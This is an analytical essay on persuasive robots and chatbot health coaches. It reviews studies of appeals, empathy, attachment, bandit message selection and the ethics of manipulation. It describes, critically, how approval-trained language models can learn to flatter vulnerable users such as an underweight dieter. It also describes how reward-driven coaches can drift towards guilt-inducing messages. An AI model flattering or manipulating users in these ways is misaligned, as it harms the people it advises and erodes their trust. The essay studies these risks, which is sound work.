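In *Is this all you can do?*, Rea, Schneider and Kanda (2021) tested a robot trainer that encouraged 24 people doing squats with either polite phrases or impolite ones, such as "Can you even make it?" People exercised harder with the impolite robot and felt competitive with it. They found the polite robot friendly, but sometimes uncompelling and disingenuous. An insult like this threatens a person's self-image, which they can immediately repair by doing another squat.

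That may be why the result would not carry over to food. If a robot scolds a dieter for eating dessert, the dieter can't undo it, and the nearest equivalent of doing another squat is skipping breakfast. Rea and colleagues also observed only one session, so they could not see how people would feel about a rude trainer after a month. Ross, Baillie and Broz tested a squash coach whose feedback included scolding, such as "That was a bad one". They compared the whole coach with solo practice in 15-minute sessions, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of the scolding.

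Xu and colleagues think researchers should study negative strategies more because few have tried them. They also warn that repeated criticism, health warnings or unflattering comparisons could leave people feeling guilty, patronised or demoralised.

### Other people, favours and the robot's feelings

Robots that promoted drinking water told passers-by that "Most people have taken something to drink". Appeals like this can work because what others do is evidence of what is sensible, and because people dislike being the odd one out. In a workplace study of snacks, a robot said that its recommendation reflected the preferences of everyone on that floor. Only three of the 39 studies used such appeals. These appeals influence people whether or not they are true, and a true one can still mislead. Most users of a diet app may well be eating less this week, but that is no reason for Ines, who is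 underweight, to do the same.

Reciprocity is the feeling that a favour should be returned. Sales staff exploit it by giving customers a small gift before asking for something. In one office study, a robot reversed the order by asking people for a favour, such as returning books, and then repaying them with exercise instructions. Two other robots taught people exercises and asked for a lesson in return, which made the exercise part of an exchange between equals.

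A robot can also ask people to do something for the robot's sake. Xu, van der Horst and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior*, had 135 people play a ten-minute guessing game on a sofa with Misty, a small robot with big eyes and a childlike voice that an experimenter secretly controlled. When Misty guessed wrong in one round, it looked disappointed and asked for comfort. Afterwards it announced a five-minute break and urged people to get up and walk around. It told 68 of them that doing so would make Misty happy, and told the other 67 that research shows active breaks improve health.

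People who heard about the robot's happiness stayed active longer than those who heard it cite research. The research was the better reason to move, because standing up does benefit health and the robot has no happiness to increase. One explanation comes from studies of couples and friends, who tend to see a healthy choice as something they do for the relationship as well as for themselves. The robot's face may also have contributed, because it looked slightly concerned when it made the personal appeal and neutral when it cited research.

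### Names, memory and expressed empathy

A person's own name catches their attention and suggests that the speaker knows them. Five studies in the 2026 review had robots use people's names. In one, a six-week trial, a robot in older people's homes reminded them to take their medicine and video-called a caregiver if they missed a dose. The calls were presumably more persuasive than the use of names. All five robots used other strategies as well, so the studies can't show how much the names contributed.

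When a coach remembers an earlier conversation, people may take it as a sign that the coach was paying attention. In one laboratory study, a robot that advised people to drink water referred back to what they had talked about. Chatbots can do this over weeks. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built an exercise coach on WhatsApp that summarised each conversation in bullet points and retrieved a few relevant points for the next conversation. One participant called the bot genuine "because it remembered what I had said to it".

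The same memory could also fail. One participant recovered from an ankle injury and asked the coach to stop treating it as an obstacle, but the coach did not update its record. Another got advice to take stretching breaks at the weekend, which made sense only for days at a desk. A coach that appears to remember but gets it wrong is riskier than one that is obviously forgetful, because users have less reason to repeat what they think it knows. A diet coach could do more damage by losing track of a food allergy or a past eating disorder.

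Li and colleagues set out to isolate the effect of empathy. Designers often assume that people who feel understood will trust a coach more and gain confidence, which is hard to test because most empathetic coaches also differ in other ways from the coaches they are compared with. The team made three versions of a coach, all running on GPT-4o. The first was instructed not to be empathetic, and the second had the model's ordinary warmth. The third looked for remarks that invite sympathy, such as "I could have done better", and answered them as health professionals had answered similar remarks. All three otherwise followed the same plan, with a conversation every two days, and each participant switched to a different version every week for six weeks.

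Thirty-three people began and only 13 provided enough data for the main analysis. Their results did not differ significantly between versions:

| | No empathy | Ordinary warmth | Clinical empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily steps (self-reported) | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in being able to follow it (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |

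Clinical empathy did better in an analysis of change over time. Intention and confidence each rose 0.011 points a day faster than with the unempathetic version, a difference of just under half a point over six weeks. Both results only narrowly reached statistical significance, and the team tested many outcomes. Of the 18 people who did not finish, nine had their last conversation with the unempathetic version, six with the ordinary one and three with the clinical one. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in five.

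Many participants didn't notice a difference in empathy, and some rated the unempathetic version as the most empathetic. A second AI model that scored the transcripts easily distinguished the unempathetic version but found no significant difference between the other two. Li and colleagues conclude that empathy influences people who don't consciously detect it. This is plausible and fits Winkle and colleagues' results with goodwill, but the data, from 13 people, are about as consistent with empathy having no effect. Steps increased over the six weeks regardless of version. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the coach, the regular check-ins or the participants' own determination was responsible.

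The team also asked all applicants what they wanted from an exercise coach. The 106 respondents leaned towards a more direct coach over a more empathetic one, and most wanted personalised advice. One participant generally liked the empathetic version but found its reflective questions overwhelming when she was very stressed, which is when a designer would most expect them to help.

### When people resist

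Reactance is the resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom. They may get angry, argue silently against the message or do the opposite of what it asks. Adding social cues to a machine could make this worse. Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2011), in *When artificial social agents try to persuade people*, reasoned that cues that make an interaction more social should also make its conflicts more social. Being told to eat less by something with a face can feel like being bossed about, whereas a printed instruction is easy to ignore.

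Ghazali, Ham and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in a laboratory in *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance*. Participants received persuasive messages from a non-robotic artificial agent, a robot with a humanlike face that spoke and blinked, or a robot that also moved its head, changed its expression and spoke with feeling. The robot with more social cues provoked more reactance, and the effect was stronger among people who felt involved in the task, as dieters usually do with their diets. *Poker Face Influence*, a conference paper on a similar comparison in a decision-making game, also reports less reactance to a robot with minimal cues.

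These results seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that more interactive robots are generally more persuasive, but both could be true, because people can comply with a robot and still resent it. Someone might stand up when a robot asks, then decide not to switch it on tomorrow. A study that measured only whether people stood up would count this as a success. Cues may also matter less than these experiments suggest. Hafizalshah (2024), in *Explication of Social Cues on Persuasive Robots for Mental Health Support*, assigned 60 young Malaysians to a robot that used more or less controlling language, with or without praise, during a game about exercise. Neither cue affected compliance, though with about 15 people in each group, only a large effect would have shown up.

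In the live experiment with Misty, personal appeals kept people moving for longer. But in an earlier study by the same group, people who watched videos of a robot making similar appeals found "I will like you more" messages less appropriate than health facts, felt more reactance and were less inclined to change their behaviour. Perhaps ten minutes of play had made the appeal seem natural in the live experiment, or perhaps people find it hard to refuse a small, disappointed-looking robot in person. How long they stayed on their feet doesn't show whether they did so out of goodwill or discomfort. In their 2026 review, Xu and colleagues accordingly ask researchers to measure adverse effects such as reactance alongside compliance.

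### Attachment to a coach

Over repeated meetings, some users develop a bond with the coach. Szondy and Fazekas (2024), in *Attachment to robots and therapeutic efficiency in mental health*, describe five features of such a bond in therapy. The client seeks closeness to the robot, turns to it for comfort in distress, feels secure enough with it to try new things, feels anxious when it is unavailable, and sees it as stronger and wiser. Szondy and Fazekas argue that a coach needs a stronger bond than a robot that only conducts interviews, because coaching lasts longer and aims to change behaviour, but a weaker one than a companion or therapist.

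Users of Autom, the weight-loss robot, found it more engaging than a computer or paper log and felt something like a working alliance with it, meaning a sense of pursuing a shared goal. In another study, university students had seven sessions with Jibo, a small robot that coached them in positive psychology. Their mood, well-being and readiness to change health behaviours improved, and they reported feeling attached to the robot. The study does not show that attachment caused the improvement, since people may also grow fond of a coach because they are getting better.

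In the Misty experiment, 66 people came back a week later for a second session, but it did not strengthen their relationship with the robot, so spending time together doesn't automatically create attachment. However, people who felt more attached to Misty responded more to its health facts. This fits the 2023 position paper in which Xu and colleagues proposed that robots could change health behaviour through relationships. It also suggests that the bond is risky, because everyone heard the same facts and attachment made them more influential without making them more accurate.

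Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coach gives 95 pieces of sound advice and five pieces of harmful advice. A detached user follows 60% of the sound advice (57 pieces) but only 20% of the harmful advice (one piece), because some of it looks odd. An attached user who trusts the coach follows 80% of both, or 76 sound pieces and four harmful ones. The bond has increased the use of good advice by a third and quadrupled the use of bad advice. That might still be worthwhile for Martin, but not for Ines, whose coach has the wrong goal.

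Attachment can also make mistakes harder to correct. One participant in Li and colleagues' study was at first reluctant to give the chatbot negative feedback about its stress exercises "because I was afraid that the bot would be mad at me". The software used those ratings to choose its next exercise, so withholding criticism would have led it to repeat exercises that didn't help. Another participant felt that a real person was watching, which motivated her to be more active. All nine people the team interviewed trusted the chatbot, and four trusted it more than they would a human, partly because they thought it more objective.

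Szondy and Fazekas suggest that companion robots could strengthen their bond with users by greeting them happily and showing signs of stress when separated from them, much as a dog does. They have lonely people in mind, who may find this comforting. If a diet coach behaved the same way, it would give Dana a reason unrelated to her health to keep logging her dinners, and would make her feel cruel for stopping.

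## How the system picks a message for each person

When Dana missed a dinner log, her coach could have sent a fact about late snacking, a comparison with other users or some praise. All three are meant to get her to do the same thing, so the system needs a way to choose between them. It can keep a record of which appeals work on Dana, learn by trial and error which message earns the most reward, or leave both the choice and the wording to an LLM. These methods differ in the data they need, their targets, and how much of the choice a designer can check afterwards.

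### Persuasion profiles

A persuasion profile is a stored estimate of which kinds of appeal work on a particular person. It depends on separating the request from the appeal used to support it. A designer can support the request "log your dinner" with an expert's recommendation (authority), a statement that most users have logged theirs (consensus), or a warning about missing a chance (scarcity). People respond to these appeals differently. Authority raises compliance on average, but it can backfire for up to 35% of people, according to earlier work cited in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012).

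A system can build a profile explicitly, from a questionnaire, or implicitly, from behaviour. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues, 2015) describes field trials of such systems. *Adaptive persuasive systems* (2012) reports a two-week experiment in which 73 people received text messages discouraging snacking. Messages chosen to match a person's questionnaire answers reduced snacking more than random or deliberately mismatched ones.

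Kaptein and van Halteren built profiles from behaviour instead. They studied a commercial exercise programme whose users wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Users got an email reminder after three days without an upload and another after six. The system counted a reminder as successful if the user uploaded within 24 hours of opening it.

The system estimated each appeal's chance of success by combining the person's own record with a starting estimate:

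*p* = (*k* + *Mμ*) / (*n* + *M*)

Here *μ* is the starting estimate, which can come from other users, and *M* is the number of observations it counts for. The person has received the appeal *n* times, and it has worked *k* of those times. Suppose appeals to authority work on 70% of other users and *M* is 10. If they have worked on Dana 3 times out of 10, the estimate for her is (3 + 7) / 20, or 50%. If they have worked 12 times out of 40, the estimate is (12 + 7) / 50, or 38%. Other people's responses count for less as Dana's own record grows.

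The system chooses which appeal to send using a method called Thompson sampling. It draws a random value for each appeal from the range that the evidence so far makes plausible, then sends the appeal with the highest draw. An appeal with little evidence has a wide range, so it sometimes has the highest draw and is sent again, while an appeal that has failed many times rarely is. The system uses random draws rather than always sending the appeal with the highest estimate because an estimate based on two or three emails could easily be wrong.

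The trial randomly assigned 1,129 users to receive a standard reminder with no persuasion principle, an authority appeal that had done best in a pretest, a random mix of appeals, or appeals chosen from their profiles. Success rates did not differ significantly overall. The standard reminder had the highest raw rate, at 28.5%, compared with 26.3% for the profiled reminders. The profiled reminders lost their effect more slowly than the standard and pretested ones, but not significantly more slowly than the random mix, so variety alone might explain their advantage. The system also had very little data to learn from, since users received about nine reminders each on average, or little more than two for each of the four types of message.

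A designer can read such a profile directly, and people wrote all the messages in advance. The profile might show 38% for authority and 55% for consensus, but it doesn't explain these numbers. Dana may distrust experts, or the authority emails may have reached her on busy days. The profile also covers only the behavior the system measured, here uploading data, and Kaptein and van Halteren had no access to users' activity levels. Because it describes how to ask and not what to ask for, a company could use the same profile to sell Dana snacks. This is one reason exploiting known weaknesses is ethically controversial.

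### A bandit that drifts towards guilt

Thompson sampling is a bandit algorithm, a method that learns which option gives the most reward by trying options and favouring those that succeed. Bandit algorithms are named after "one-armed bandits", or slot machines, because a gambler choosing among several machines has the same problem. A persuasion profile needs separate estimates for each person, but a bandit can also pool everyone's responses. A contextual bandit also takes the user's circumstances into account, such as mood or the time of day.

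The simplest bandit keeps an average reward, *Q*, for each message. After sending a message for the *n*th time and receiving reward *r*, it updates the average:

*Q* ← *Q* + (*r* − *Q*) / *n*

Suppose Dana's coach has two messages for evenings when she hasn't logged her dinner. One makes her feel guilty ("You promised you would do this") and the other is informative ("Logging takes about a minute"). The reward is 1 if she logs her dinner and 0 if she doesn't. The guilt message has worked five times out of nine, so its average is 0.56. If it works again, the average rises by (1 − 0.56) / 10, to 0.60.

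In the long run, the guilt message succeeds 6 times in 10 and the informative one 5 times in 10. If the bandit sends the message with the higher average nine times out of ten and picks at random the rest of the time, it eventually sends the guilt message on 95% of evenings. This can happen even if no designer prefers guilt. The bandit records only whether Dana logged her dinner, not how she feels.

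Now suppose distress follows 40% of guilt messages and 5% of informative ones. Over 100 such evenings, the bandit's mix produces between 59 and 60 logged dinners and about 38 distressing evenings. Sending only the informative message would produce 50 logged dinners and five distressing evenings. The bandit's mix therefore adds nine or ten logged dinners and about 33 distressing evenings.

A designer can change this by subtracting a penalty, *L*, from the reward whenever distress occurs. The average rewards are then:

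- guilt: 0.6 − 0.4*L*
- informative: 0.5 − 0.05*L*

The system picks the informative message when 0.35*L* is greater than 0.1, that is, when *L* is above about 0.29. A designer who sets *L* lower accepts at least three and a half extra distressing evenings for each extra logged dinner. A system with no penalty makes this trade automatically, though few designers would defend it if they saw it written down.

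The penalty works only if the system measures distress. An app that records only whether Dana logged her dinner will never apply it, however high *L* is. Partial measurement can also skew the choice of message, because people who feel guilty may close the app instead of reporting their distress. If the system detects a tenth of the distress after guilt messages but half of the distress after informative ones, the recorded rates are 4% and 2.5%, and *L* must exceed 6.7 to reverse the choice. The app could ask Dana how she feels after each message, but frequent questions are also a burden.

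Bandits also learn slowly when the differences are small. After ten tries of each message, the informative one would have the better record about a quarter of the time. A conventional experiment would need nearly 400 tries of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take about two years at one message a day. Designers therefore often pool data from many users, which leaves each person's own responses with little influence on the messages that person receives.

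### Planning several messages ahead

An ordinary bandit algorithm chooses messages by their immediate results. Reinforcement learning can also account for how a message changes the person's state, because someone who feels more motivated today may respond better next week. *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2022) lists several factors such a system can use: which message has worked best before, the person's current state, their state afterwards, and how similar they are to the people whose data trained the system.

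Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2023), in *Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach*, tested the idea with Sam, a text-based coach for smokers. In each of up to five sessions, Sam proposed an activity, such as picturing one's desired future self, and then asked about the smoker's motivation and circumstances. The final model used only three of the answers: whether people wanted to do the activity, whether they felt they needed to, and whether something would remind them. Splitting each answer into high and low gives eight possible states.

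Sam then cited experts, appealed to the smoker's commitment, mentioned what other people do, helped them make an if-then plan, or did not persuade them at all. At the next session it asked how much effort they had put in, from 0 to 10. The reward was 0 for average effort, 1 for the maximum and −1 for none. The model gives each state *s* a value:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [*R*(*s*, *a*) + 0.85 × Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*)]

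In this formula, *R* is the expected reward for using strategy *a* in that state, and *P* is the probability that the person will be in state *s′* next time. The factor of 0.85 makes later rewards count for less, but they still count, so a strategy with a slightly worse immediate result can be chosen if it tends to leave people more motivated. The policy is easy to inspect because it lists the best strategy for each of eight states.

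The data came from 671 daily smokers. Those who scored low on all three questions had an average reward of −0.52, compared with 0.25 for those who scored high on all three. Albers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if Sam always used the best strategy. The simulation started with equal numbers of smokers in each state. After 20 rounds, 63% were in the best state and 7% were in the worst. After 100 rounds, the average reward was 0.17 with the best strategy, 0.02 with an average one and −0.13 with the worst.

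The choice of message therefore seems to matter somewhat, but no smokers took part in those 100 rounds. The simulation also assumes that people respond to a strategy the same way every time they see it, which is doubtful. The reward was self-reported effort on preparatory activities, so the model could improve its score without helping anyone quit.

The choice of target also determines who gets help. Albers, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback*, used data from 679 smokers and vapers to model how a human coach should divide limited time among users of a chatbot. A model that maximised total benefit favoured the people who would gain most from feedback, but also those who were already doing well and wanted feedback. A designer who wants to help people who are struggling has to give them extra weight, and deciding how much is an ethical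 judgement, like choosing *L*.

*Automated Messaging Delivered Alongside Behavioral Treatment for Weight Loss* describes Project ReLearn, a trial with an "AI-optimized" programme. Each week for 11 months, people in this programme receive either a small group session by video, a 12-minute individual call or an automated message.

### Letting a language model choose and write

An LLM can choose the appeal and write the message in one step. It draws on what it learned in training and on whatever the designer includes in the prompt, such as instructions, the user's own words and earlier messages. It normally doesn't optimise anything during the conversation. Its tendencies come from earlier training and don't change when Dana logs a dinner, unless the makers use her data to train it again.

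With a generative model, designers can read the prompt and every reply, but they can't look up why it chose a message, as they could with a table of success rates. They can ask the model to explain its choice, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the message. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, conclude that designers can't control such a system's behaviour directly and can only guide it through the information it has about itself, the user and the situation.

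In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) examined what an LLM does with that freedom. They told GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model now long out of date, to act as a robot persuading a patient to attend physiotherapy. They generated 14 dialogues, giving the model different information each time, such as a personality, the patient's age or the benefits of physiotherapy. The patient's lines were always the same: he or she was not in the mood, then still not up for it, then had knee pain, and finally seemed to have the flu.

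The model mostly expressed empathy and promoted the benefits of physiotherapy, and the researchers found no manipulative tactics. In all 14 dialogues it stopped persuading when the patient mentioned the flu. When the patient mentioned knee pain, it suggested an adjusted session in all but three dialogues, often saying that this might help the knee, although nothing in its instructions supported that. The suggestion might be right for some knees but could harm others, and a physiotherapist would want to examine the knee first. Care professionals recommend three attempts at persuasion when there is no risk of harm, but in four dialogues the model offered alternatives after the patient's second refusal.

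The study included only one dialogue for each set of instructions, so it can't show how often the model would make either mistake. Vonschallen and colleagues later generated five of the dialogues 100 times each with GPT-3.5 and two newer models, and found broadly similar wording. But they compared only vocabulary, and two replies about a sore knee can share most of their words yet give opposite advice.

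Designers can make the reasoning easier to inspect by writing the arguments themselves. Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, built a system that stores arguments and counterarguments along with estimates of what the user believes and cares about. In their example, a student reluctant to quit smoking might fear either losing weight or gaining it, and an adviser who guesses wrong will answer a worry the student doesn't have. In an experiment, the system persuaded people better than a version that ignored their beliefs and concerns. A designer can see which belief the system attributed to the student and correct it. However, somebody has to collect the arguments first, and the system can't respond to a worry that nobody anticipated.

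### Five methods in one app

Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods in *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, a four-week study of exercise messages with 54 people, mostly university students. Each day, participants answered questions about their mood, stress and confidence and wrote a short reflection. The app then chose one of five methods at random to produce a message, and participants rated how helpful it was from 1 to 5.

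Every message used one of four behaviour change techniques: self-monitoring, describing the benefits of exercise, describing the costs of inactivity, or comparison with other people. The methods differed in how they chose the technique and who wrote the final wording.

| Method | Choice of technique | Wording | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random templates | Chance | Psychologists | 2.62 |
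| Bandit with templates | Bandit | Psychologists | 2.76 |
| LLM alone | LLM | LLM | 3.79 |
| LLM with history | LLM, given earlier messages and ratings | LLM | 3.89 |
| Bandit with LLM | Bandit | LLM | 3.79 |

Messages worded by the LLM scored about one point higher than templates, but using a bandit to choose the technique did not make messages seem more helpful than using an LLM alone. Interviews with nine participants suggest this was because people who had written about their day wanted a reply that took it into account, which a template could not do, however well the bandit had chosen it.

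The result is weaker evidence about bandits in general. Each of the two bandits sent fewer than 200 messages, divided among four techniques, so neither had much chance to learn. Both pooled all participants' ratings, though they took a few personal traits into account. The study's main outcome was how helpful a message seemed, so the ratings can't show which method got people to exercise more.

When the LLM chose freely, it described the benefits of exercise in 60 to 70% of messages. The bandits varied their choices more because Thompson sampling keeps trying options whose value is uncertain. Participants rated messages about benefits highest, so the LLM's heavy use of them may not have been a mistake. But an LLM that keeps using one technique may miss another that works better for a particular user. Some participants liked discovering approaches they would not have picked themselves. However,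 the bandits also chose more messages about the dangers of inactivity, which participants rated lowest. Hofer and colleagues suggest telling the LLM to try a different technique occasionally, but they did not test this.

### When approval is the reward

The bandits in that study learned only from helpfulness ratings. Companies also commonly train LLMs on people's judgements of their replies, making highly rated kinds of reply more likely. This teaches a model to be clear and polite, because people like such replies, but people also like hearing that they are right. If agreement earns better ratings than correction, training will favour agreement even when the user is wrong. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

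A model can also learn to flatter only the people who reward flattery. Suppose that 98 out of 100 users of a diet coach prefer candour, approving of 70% of candid replies and 60% of flattering ones. The other two are like Ines, who is underweight and eats too little. They approve of 90% of replies that praise their restraint and only 20% of replies that question it. If the model can't distinguish between the users, it gets more approval by being candid with everyone (69%) than by flattering everyone (about 61%). But LLMs can often infer a good deal about people from what they write, and a model that is candid with the 98 and flatters the other two gets 70.4% approval.

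Training would therefore push the model towards praising the users whom praise harms most. Nobody would have to intend this. It would also be hard to notice, because overall approval rises by little more than one percentage point, and a reviewer who reads 20 random conversations has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none with a user like Ines. If the company also rewards return visits, the model can be rewarded twice for flattery, when Ines approves of a reply and when she comes back. She might come to depend on the coach for reassurance that her friends and doctors won't give her.

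These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that people can like a message without benefiting from it. *Evaluation of computer-tailored motivational messaging in a health promotion context* (2019) reports a randomised trial in which adapting messages to the recipient improved people's attitudes to the messages but did not necessarily change their behaviour in the longer term. A system trained on those attitudes would have learned to write messages that people liked more, whether or not the messages changed their behaviour.

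Ratings can reward pressure as well as flattery. Vonschallen and colleagues asked 27 people to read five of the physiotherapy dialogues and say whether each of the robot's messages would have convinced them. The more assertive a message seemed, the more convincing people found it, and this was by far the strongest relationship in the study. A model trained on such ratings would learn to sound confident whether or not it had grounds for its advice about the knee. However, the raters were imagining themselves as the patient, and real patients might resent a pushy robot.

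### What irrelevant advice costs

Sending everyone the same carefully checked messages could avoid many of these problems, but it can also do harm. One of Hofer and colleagues' participants wrote about the death of a close relative and received a generic reply. Another felt that the replies did not match the energy of what they had written and was "very unmotivated by any exercise suggested". A third liked being compared with other people but said that a comparison could be "beneficial or detrimental" depending on her mood, so a system that ignores mood will sometimes send a comparison when it is detrimental.

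Sending no message is sometimes better than sending another one. In the model of a human coach's time, always giving feedback eventually raised effort by 0.65 points on a ten-point scale compared with never giving it. The best policy, which withheld feedback in some states, did better than always giving it.

Personalising what a coach recommends may help more than personalising how it persuades. Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies*, point out that the personal relevance of an activity had a large effect on effort in their earlier work with Sam, while adapting the appeal had a small one. They therefore used data from 542 smokers to train a new model that chooses the activity itself. In simulations, considering the skills and knowledge people already had improved the results by up to 22%, and considering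 which ones they thought useful added another 13%. A diet coach that used this approach might suggest something that addresses Dana's tiredness instead of looking for a better way to request dinner logs.

This kind of personalisation can still make people more likely to follow advice, whether the advice is good or bad. In the UK advice trial, giving the model personal details made people slightly more likely to follow what it said. But this personalisation also gives users more useful advice, whereas a persuasion profile only changes how the advice is presented.

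Even the choice between guilt and information can be safer when it is personalised. Suppose one user in ten is like Ines, and that guilt messages distress all of them but only a third of the others, so the average is still 40%. With a penalty of 0.25, a bandit that pools everyone's data scores guilt at 0.50 and information at 0.49, so it chooses guilt for everyone. A bandit with separate estimates for Ines scores guilt at only 0.35 and switches to information. To learn this, however, it has to either ask her about past eating problems or send her guilt messages until the score for guilt falls.

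## When health persuasion becomes manipulation

Someone can share a diet coach's goal, benefit from its results and still object to how it got them. People often call such methods manipulation, a word that philosophers and designers define in several incompatible ways. The differences are easiest to see in particular messages. Suppose that at eight in the evening Dana gets one of these from her coach:

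- a plain fact: "A tablespoon of olive oil has about 120 calories."
- a reminder she set up herself: "It's eight o'clock, time to log dinner."
- a plea: "I'll be sad if you skip today."
- a false claim: "Most people on this plan reached their goal." (Only three in ten did.)

### Rules for designers

In their 1999 article, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander propose eight principles and suggest that the more of them a design violates, the more likely it is to be unethical. Some concern goals, motives, privacy and responsibility for predictable outcomes. Three directly concern how a message persuades. Designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, and the technology must not misinform people to persuade them. The third, which they call the golden rule, is that designers should never try to persuade others of anything they would not agree to be persuaded of themselves.

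The rule against misinforming has no exceptions, so it forbids the false claim. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander apply it even to a bathroom scale that underreports a teenage girl's weight to protect her from an eating disorder. Their reason is practical. People expect a car salesman to distort the truth and watch for it, but they have no such instinct about a scale. If the girl discovers the lie by using another scale, she may stop trusting persuasive devices altogether. This reasoning is weaker for lies that nobody can discover, and Dana can't check how other users did.

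The disclosure rule has an exception for cases where disclosure would "significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal". Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014), in *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?*, cite earlier evidence that telling people about an influence strategy can make it less effective. The exception could therefore cover exactly the tactics that work because people don't notice them.

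The golden rule has a different weakness. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* objects that it works only if users resemble the designer. A designer with an easy relationship with food might accept a calorie target and then give one to a user with an eating disorder. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander support their rule with the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", asking designers to imagine not knowing whether they will be the persuader or the person persuaded. The rule would be stronger if designers also imagined not knowing whether they would be Martin, who benefits from eating less, or Ines, whom it harms. They would still have to find out what life is like for Ines, and there are few good tools for learning this from vulnerable users.

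Read literally, the golden rule covers only what people are persuaded to do, so a designer who would accept being persuaded to log dinner could use a plea to get users to log theirs. If the rule also covers methods, it forbids the plea only to designers who would resent receiving it.

### Influence that people can't see or control

Smids argues in *The voluntariness of persuasive technology* that the most important ethical question is whether people change voluntarily. Coercive technology controls people by force or a credible threat. Manipulative technology influences them in ways they are not aware of and cannot control. Smids judges a case by asking whether an outside influence controls the user and whether the user acts intentionally.

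The fact and the reminder pass, because Dana can see what they are for and ignore them. The false claim probably fails, because she can read it but doesn't know that the statistic influencing her is made up. The plea may pass or fail. If she notices the pressure and can resist it, she acts voluntarily, but people don't always notice. Many users of the exercise coach that varied its empathy could not tell the versions apart.

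A master's thesis, *Toward a Philosophy and Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, uses the Elaboration Likelihood Model to distinguish persuasion from manipulation differently. It holds that persuasion always leaves people able to weigh the arguments, even if they end up relying on surface cues. The plea counts as persuasion by this test, since Dana can ask herself whether a program's sadness is a reason to log her dinner and decide that it isn't. But the false claim seems to count too, because it gives her something to weigh, so the test needs a separate rule against lying.

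Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation*, define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making", typically by exploiting a vulnerability in how that person makes decisions. *Two ethical concerns* adopts their definition. By this standard, open appeals are acceptable, including emotional ones, but the false claim is not, because it exploits Dana's tendency to follow other people and hides the figure that would let her resist.

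Under their test, whether the plea is manipulative also depends on why the coach sent it. If every user who misses a dinner gets the same plea, nothing about the influence is hidden from Dana. If the coach sent it because her persuasion profile shows that guilt works on her, part of the influence is hidden, and the plea targets a weakness that the system has measured and that she may not know she has.

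Some accounts of manipulation don't require it to be hidden. In *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) describe it as persuading users to do things they may not have wanted to do. Their examples include messages that openly use guilt, such as "Why are you ignoring me?" This fits ordinary usage, since most people would call a parent's "after all I've done for you" manipulative even though it conceals nothing.

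### Persuasion as communication

In *Moralische Maschinen?*, Spahn (2011) starts from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that anyone who communicates implicitly claims four things: that the message is understandable, true and appropriate in the situation, and that the speaker is sincere. Spahn applies these claims to persuasive devices because they send messages too. For example, a Honda dashboard shows little plants growing when the driver saves fuel, as a message to keep it up.

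A dashboard can't be sincere, so Spahn judges sincerity by the intentions of its designers, its manufacturer or whoever installs it. Users must be able to trust that the persuasion is in their interest. Half-truths and exaggerations are often persuasive, but they are hard to reconcile with sincerity. Numbers are easier to verify than social feedback. Dana can look up the calories in olive oil, but it is unclear what would make the coach's "Great dinner!" true, or who decided which dinners count as great.

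Nickel and Spahn, in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, add that persuasion should be what they call symmetrical communication, in which each side can assess and answer the other's reasons and either might change its mind. One-way communication wrongs no one when it only informs, as a road sign does, but when it aims to change behaviour, it treats the person as an instrument for someone else's purposes. On this view, the fact is acceptable as information, and the reminder is acceptable as long as Dana can change it. The plea is not acceptable, because the only reason it offers is a feeling that does not exist.

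*Are persuasive technologies really able to communicate?* objects that most persuasive technology offers no reasons or arguments, so standards for discussion suit only a few of its strategies. The objection is fair for a flashing light, but it has less force against a coach built on an LLM, which can explain itself and respond to criticism. Such a coach still isn't necessarily open to persuasion. If its instructions fix the goal at half a kilo a week, it can respond politely to everything Dana says without ever changing the goal. To meet Nickel and Spahn's condition, it would have to be able to change the goal when she gives it a good reason.

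### Where the tests disagree

| | Rules for designers | Voluntariness | Communication | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain fact** | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| **Requested reminder** | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| **"I'll be sad"** | Forbidden if it counts as misinforming | Permitted if Dana notices the pressure and can resist it | Forbidden | Permitted unless the reason for choosing it is hidden |
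| **False claim** | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The tests agree on three of the four messages, but a small change to a message can make them disagree. Suppose 1,000 people start the plan, 400 finish it, and 300 of those reach their goal. The message "Three out of four people who finished the plan reached their goal" is true, although only three in ten of those who started did. Read literally, the rule against misinforming permits this message. Spahn's sincerity requirement forbids it if the company chose the figure because it misleads. The hidden-influence test also counts against it, since Dana doesn't know about the 600 people who dropped out.

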